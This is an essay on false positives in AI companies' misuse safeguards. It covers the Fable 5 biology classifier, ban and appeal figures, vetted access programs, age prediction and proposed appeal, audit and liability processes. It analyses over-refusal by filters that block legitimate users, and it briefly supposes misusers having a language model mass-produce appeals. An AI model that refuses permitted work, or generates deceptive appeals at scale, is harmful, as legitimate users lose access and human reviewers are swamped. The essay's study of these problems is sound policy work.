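When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. If people's questions stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 earlier blocks were on questions that the company now allows. By that standard, the original filter's precision was at most about 15%, close to the 12% of BBVA's old card-fraud system.

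Fable 5 still doesn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design that Anthropic considers dual-use, so researchers can't rely on it for drug development. Some legitimate questions are hard to tell apart from harmful ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

In November 2026 Anthropic instead paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its chief executive, Amodei (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei called the delay costly. A company that delays a launch loses sales, so it has a stronger reason to fix its filter than one that launches with a crude filter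 and leaves most of the harm to the users it wrongly blocks.

Fable 5's filter for requests about developing AI models was at first invisible to users. Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic promised to show users every switch. This correction was important because people can't contest a restriction they don't know about.

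### Account bans

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and other breaches of its terms. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form to ask the safeguards team to investigate. She can also export her data, which reduces the harm of waiting for a reply, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. The company warns that its replies are slower than normal. Someone who has only received a warning can contest it by email.

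Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the newest counts of bans and appeals. The table adds Anthropic's figures for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2025, with percentages calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals as a share of bans | Bans reversed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% | 1,500 | 4.2% |
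| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. The higher overturn rate could mean that it made more mistakes, reviewed appeals better or received stronger ones. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, at least 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total, were wrong. Nobody appealed about 11 million bans. Many of those accounts may belong to people who open accounts in bulk and wouldn't bother to appeal, but the totals don't separate them from ordinary users. The figures would be much more useful if Anthropic broke them down by reason for the ban.

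### Vetted access for security and biology

A security researcher may need help that a company's filters deny to everyone else. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access to advanced hacking abilities should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's scheme to banks' know-your-customer checks. The comparison is apt because both rely on verifiable facts about a person.

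Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Applicants verify who they are, describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. Individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, up from two in an earlier version, *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Anthropic lists general factors behind refusals, such as the nature of an organisation's work and whether the organisation mainly serves military or law-enforcement customers. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access, and its instructions describe no appeal against a refusal or withdrawal. The US government also takes part in reviewing applications for the highest tier, so an appeal to Anthropic alone might not be enough.

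Members who are blocked while doing their approved work have a better way to challenge the block. Anthropic (2026) told one member by email that its team would review a specific block if the member reported it as a false positive. Biologists have a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

Individual members of Daybreak, OpenAI's security scheme, need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. If someone's account remains ineligible after the identity check, support staff can't override the decision or give details about the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some members' access after fixing what it called its own error in the verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, without promising to restore their access. If the error had let in people who didn't qualify, a new check was reasonable, but OpenAI could have done it before removing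 anyone.

The penalty for not meeting a security requirement is better designed. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members without the required key return to standard access and can keep using ChatGPT.

### Adults whom software takes for children

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the company estimates whether users are under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. If Ruth, an adult, spent a month helping her nephew with his homework, the software might mistake her for a teenager. OpenAI would move her to a version with extra protections, such as limits on violent or sexual content, and tell her by email and in the app. Her account would stay active. She could reverse the change by giving a live selfie, an identity document or both to Persona, a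 verification company, after which OpenAI would stop estimating her age.

Of the four gates, this one most resembles the bank's text message. Ruth can prove her age in minutes, and she can keep using the service until she does. But handing over a passport photo is a bigger request than replying "YES", even though Persona deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI.

Claude is for adults only, so a user whose age is estimated wrongly can lose their account. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) described a Claude account that Anthropic had paused because the company suspected a child was using it. The age check kept failing to recognise the user's face, and the verification link was due to expire in 28 days. One post isn't evidence of how common this problem is, but it illustrates why a face scan shouldn't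 be the only way to verify age. For its general identity checks, Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a contact form (*Identity verification on Claude*).

Sometimes an AI system refuses access because of an error in another company's records. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, new laws in some US states make app stores verify users' ages and share them with app developers, and Claude turns away anyone the store lists as under 18. An adult wrongly listed as a minor presumably has to get the app store to correct the entry, just as Ruth needs the collector to correct its record of her namesake's debt.

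### Which mechanisms carry over

The table shows how five older mechanisms fare against the conditions that made them work. Each cell covers first payments or credit, then an AI company's ban or refusal for suspected misuse. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections and the companies' own pages.

| Mechanism | Truth can be checked | New evidence is cheap | Decider loses by false positives | Mistaken release can be undone | Rival provider | Enforceable right |
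|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick confirmation (card blocks) | Yes → no | Yes → no | A little → a little | Mostly → partly | Often → often | No → no |
| Stated reasons (credit refusals) | Mostly → partly | Yes → partly | A little → a little | Rarely → partly | Often → often | Yes → rarely |
| Reinvestigation (credit reports) | Yes → partly | Yes → partly | Rarely → a little | Yes → partly | No → often | Yes → rarely |
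| Human review (loans) | Partly → partly | Yes → partly | A little → a little | Rarely → partly | Often → often | In some places → rarely |
| Outside review (ombudsmen) | Mostly → partly | Mostly → partly | Yes, through case fees → a little | Mostly → partly | Often → often | Yes → rarely |

Quick confirmation is the method that transfers least well to AI systems. Unlike the bank's text message, an AI company's message would go to the person it suspects, and a poisoner would give the same answer as Ruth. The method still works for checking identity, age and whether an account has been hijacked, but it can't confirm what someone intends to do with an answer.

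The other mechanisms are still partly useful. A company can record which classifier flagged a request, so it can truthfully tell Ruth that hers was flagged for toxicology. It can't give her four principal reasons, because this kind of classifier has no scorecard to take them from. Reinvestigation is in one way easier than at a credit bureau, because the company may already have the conversation and doesn't need to ask a collector. The record can show that a suspicious phrase came from a file, or that the messages began after a login from another country, but not why someone asked.

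A human reviewer can consider the context, such as a letter from Ruth's father's doctor or a contract that authorises a security researcher to test a client's network. An outside reviewer can do the same if the company must hand over the file.

Even if the company cuts off access again, it can't take back an answer it has already given. But if it switches Ruth to a weaker model instead of banning her, a mistaken restriction does her less harm, because she loses only the difference between the two models' answers. That is a good reason to require less process for a switch than for a ban.

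Competition gives Ruth some protection, since she can take most questions to another company. But OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona for identity checks, so if Persona can't read her passport, she could fail both companies' checks.

Users have few legal rights to challenge a restriction. Article 22 of the GDPR might cover a ban on a developer's work account, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a refusal to answer one question. Anthropic says the EU's Digital Services Act covers only certain features of Claude.ai, so a banned user may not be able to take the ban to one of the EU's dispute bodies. Loan refusals by an AI gatekeeper are different, because credit law applies whatever software the lender uses.

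In credit reporting, Equifax left most uploaded documents unread even though the facts were checkable and people had a strong legal right to an investigation. AI companies have weaker evidence and fewer legal duties, so they need some other reason to care about false positives.

### One hundred million users

Suppose an AI model has 100 million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 misuses it in a given month. Detection software catches 90% of the misusers and flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 misusers and 99,990 other people, so its precision, the share of flagged users who misused the model, is about 8%.

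The company can calculate how many reviewers it needs by assuming that 10% of the wrongly flagged people and half of the flagged misusers appeal, that each appeal takes 15 minutes to review, and that a reviewer works 160 hours a month. The second column of figures also assumes that each appealing misuser has a language model write ten appeals.

| | One appeal each | Ten appeals from each misuser |
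|---|---|---|
| Appeals from wrongly flagged people | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Appeals from misusers | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| Hours of work | 3,625 | 13,750 |
| Reviewers needed | 23 | 86 |
| Honest share of appeals | 69% | 18% |

Twenty-three reviewers is a very small staff for a service with 100 million users, so the company can hardly claim it can't afford human review. The same calculation gives about 104 reviewers for Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in six months.

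The drop from 69% to 18% could do more damage than the extra work. The software is as accurate as before, but reviewers now see four bad appeals for every good one and may start rejecting appeals out of habit. The overturn rate would also fall, and an outsider could mistake that for better software. This is partly why Anthropic's overturn rate of 10.6% is hard to interpret.

The company can solve much of the problem by treating all appeals from one account as a single case. If appellants must log in to the banned account, as Anthropic requires, software can merge the duplicates at almost no cost. The company then needs only about 23 reviewers again, unless the misusers also have many accounts. But users whose accounts have been hacked may be unable to log in, so they need another way to appeal.

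None of this helps the 89,991 wrongly flagged people who never appeal. The company would have to audit a random sample of flags to find out how many there are.

### What a more capable system improves and worsens

A better classifier would help more people than any appeals process. If the software in the example wrongly flagged only 0.01% of honest users and still caught 90% of misusers, wrong flags would fall from 99,990 to 9,999. Even then, only 47% of flagged users would be misusers, so the company would still need an appeals process, though it would handle fewer appeals.

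A capable system can also read all the evidence. It could compare Ruth's question with the prescription she uploaded last week and infer that she was probably caring for a patient. And it can help honest people write appeals, especially if they struggle with the language or the forms, although anyone Anthropic has banned will have to get that help from another company's model.

An AI system's ability to read everything also makes its decisions harder to contest. Ruth could check the five entries on a scorecard in a few minutes. If an AI system judges her on two years of conversations, she has no comparable way to check its data. She might have written something alarming as a joke or for a short story. The company should at least identify the conversations that counted most, unless that would reveal too much about the filter.

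Companies are beginning to judge accounts as well as requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests. This should help people with a long, clean record, but newcomers would have none, like loan applicants without a credit history. If a mistaken ban lowered someone's trust rating, reversing the ban should also restore the rating.

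Frequent changes to models and filters also make old decisions harder to review. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier about two months after launch, so a reviewer who opened an old case in August might have found that the filter no longer flagged the same question. To decide whether the original flag was justified, the company has to keep the old version of the classifier and the material it read. But an update also makes some errors easy to find. The company can rerun previously flagged questions through the new classifier and lift any warning or ban that depended on questions it now allows.

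The most serious risk arises when many gatekeepers use the same model. Suppose five companies each wrongly refuse 2% of honest applicants. If their mistakes were unrelated, all five would refuse only about three honest applicants in a billion. If they used the same model with the same settings, all five would refuse the same one in 50, and applying to another of the five would not help those people. Separate models would help less than this comparison suggests, because their mistakes also overlap.

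### Rights, audits or discretion

The case for extending existing legal rights rests on how firms behave without them. In 2025, Equifax, which was under a federal order, kept correcting credit reports after complaints, while reported corrections at Experian almost stopped. An AI company's appeal form is mostly a voluntary service, and the company can shorten, slow or close it whenever reviewers become expensive. Many people now depend on their AI accounts for work. A law could require notice, a general reason, a human review and access to an independent reviewer for every account ban. The UK's new rules on closing bank accounts suggest that companies could afford to provide at least notice and reasons.

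Such rights would do little for most people the software misjudges, which is the best argument for audits. In the example, perfect reviewers would correct 9,999 mistakes a month. Halving the false positive rate would prevent 49,995, including those affecting people who would never have appealed. An auditor can test a filter with thousands of harmless questions and require improvements. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. These evaluators look for dangers, but they or similar teams could also measure false positives.

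Liability is usually paired with audits. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that the law needs both regulation and liability. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. Liability for misuse alone would increase false positives. A company that faces a ruinous lawsuit over one missed attacker, and no penalty for 10,000 wrongful bans, will ban more people, just as banks that fear money-laundering fines close too many accounts. Companies should therefore also be liable for wrongful bans.

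Companies can reply that some misuse is too dangerous for this kind of balancing. Suppose one flagged biology question in a million came from someone who would use the answer to cause $10 billion of damage. Answering all the flagged questions would then cause an average of $10,000 of damage per question, far more than most honest users lose when a weaker model answers. A tribunal that made the company justify each refusal might also force it to reveal how the filter works, and nobody could undo the harm if the tribunal was wrong. A company with such a duty might not release the model at all, and Anthropic's November pause shows that this threat is credible.

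This argument strongly supports giving a company wide discretion over which biology and hacking questions its model will answer, even when 15% or fewer of its blocks are correct. It doesn't justify hiding a refusal, ignoring evidence that a hacker sent the messages, or keeping a 40-year-old in a teenager's version of the service. It also depends on probabilities that outsiders can't check, and a company can defend almost any block by imagining a large enough disaster. An independent auditor should therefore see the company's probability estimates.

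The three approaches suit different restrictions. Companies should have discretion to block individual answers, as long as their filters are audited. People should have rights over their accounts, because a ban takes away far more than a blocked answer does and usually raises questions that evidence can help settle.

### A process scaled to the restriction

The table sets out a process in order, with more demanding steps for more severe restrictions. Reduced access includes being limited to the teenage version of a service and losing vetted status.

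| Step | Refused request | Reduced access | Account ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep safe access open | A weaker model answers | The standard account stays open | The user can export data; a suspension comes before a permanent ban unless the danger is grave |
| 2. State the reason | The general topic, and whether the message or other material caused the flag | The requirement that the person failed | The rule, the dates, and whether a person or software decided |
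| 3. Check simple facts | None, because the user can't prove intent | Age or identity, with a route that needs no face scan | Identity, if someone may have hijacked the account |
| 4. Take evidence | A one-click report | Documents about the person's age, work or employer | A written explanation and supporting documents |
| 5. Review | Staff examine a sample of reports | A person decides within seven days | A person who can restore the account decides within seven days, or three if the user needs it for work |
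| 6. Allow outside review | Auditors test the filter | An independent reviewer, if the person's work depends on the access | An independent reviewer whose decision binds the company |
| 7. Count and repair | Publish the estimated false positive rate for each filter | Publish the number of adults wrongly restricted | Audit unappealed bans and search for similar mistakes |

Some cases need exceptions. When a company suspects somebody of working on a weapon, it should keep the account closed during the review and can withhold details that would help others avoid detection. An independent reviewer would then read the full file, as in a money-laundering case. The company should also base the process on how severe a restriction has become in practice. If its filters switch a toxicologist to a weaker model 30 times in a week, she has effectively lost access and should get the process for reduced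 access, including a route to vetted status.

Small companies could share a review body and pay it a flat fee per case. The body should be able to see the conversations, the rule and the version of the software that made the decision.

The process also needs to make false positives cost the company money. Suppose it had to credit $20 to every user whose ban it reversed. In the example with 100 million users, if every flag led to a ban and reviewers reversed every mistaken ban that users appealed, the credits would cost about $200,000 a month. If the company also had to search for similar mistakes and found all 99,990, the cost would be about $2 million, or two cents per user. A company of this size could afford that, and the amount is large enough to pay for a team that improves the filter.
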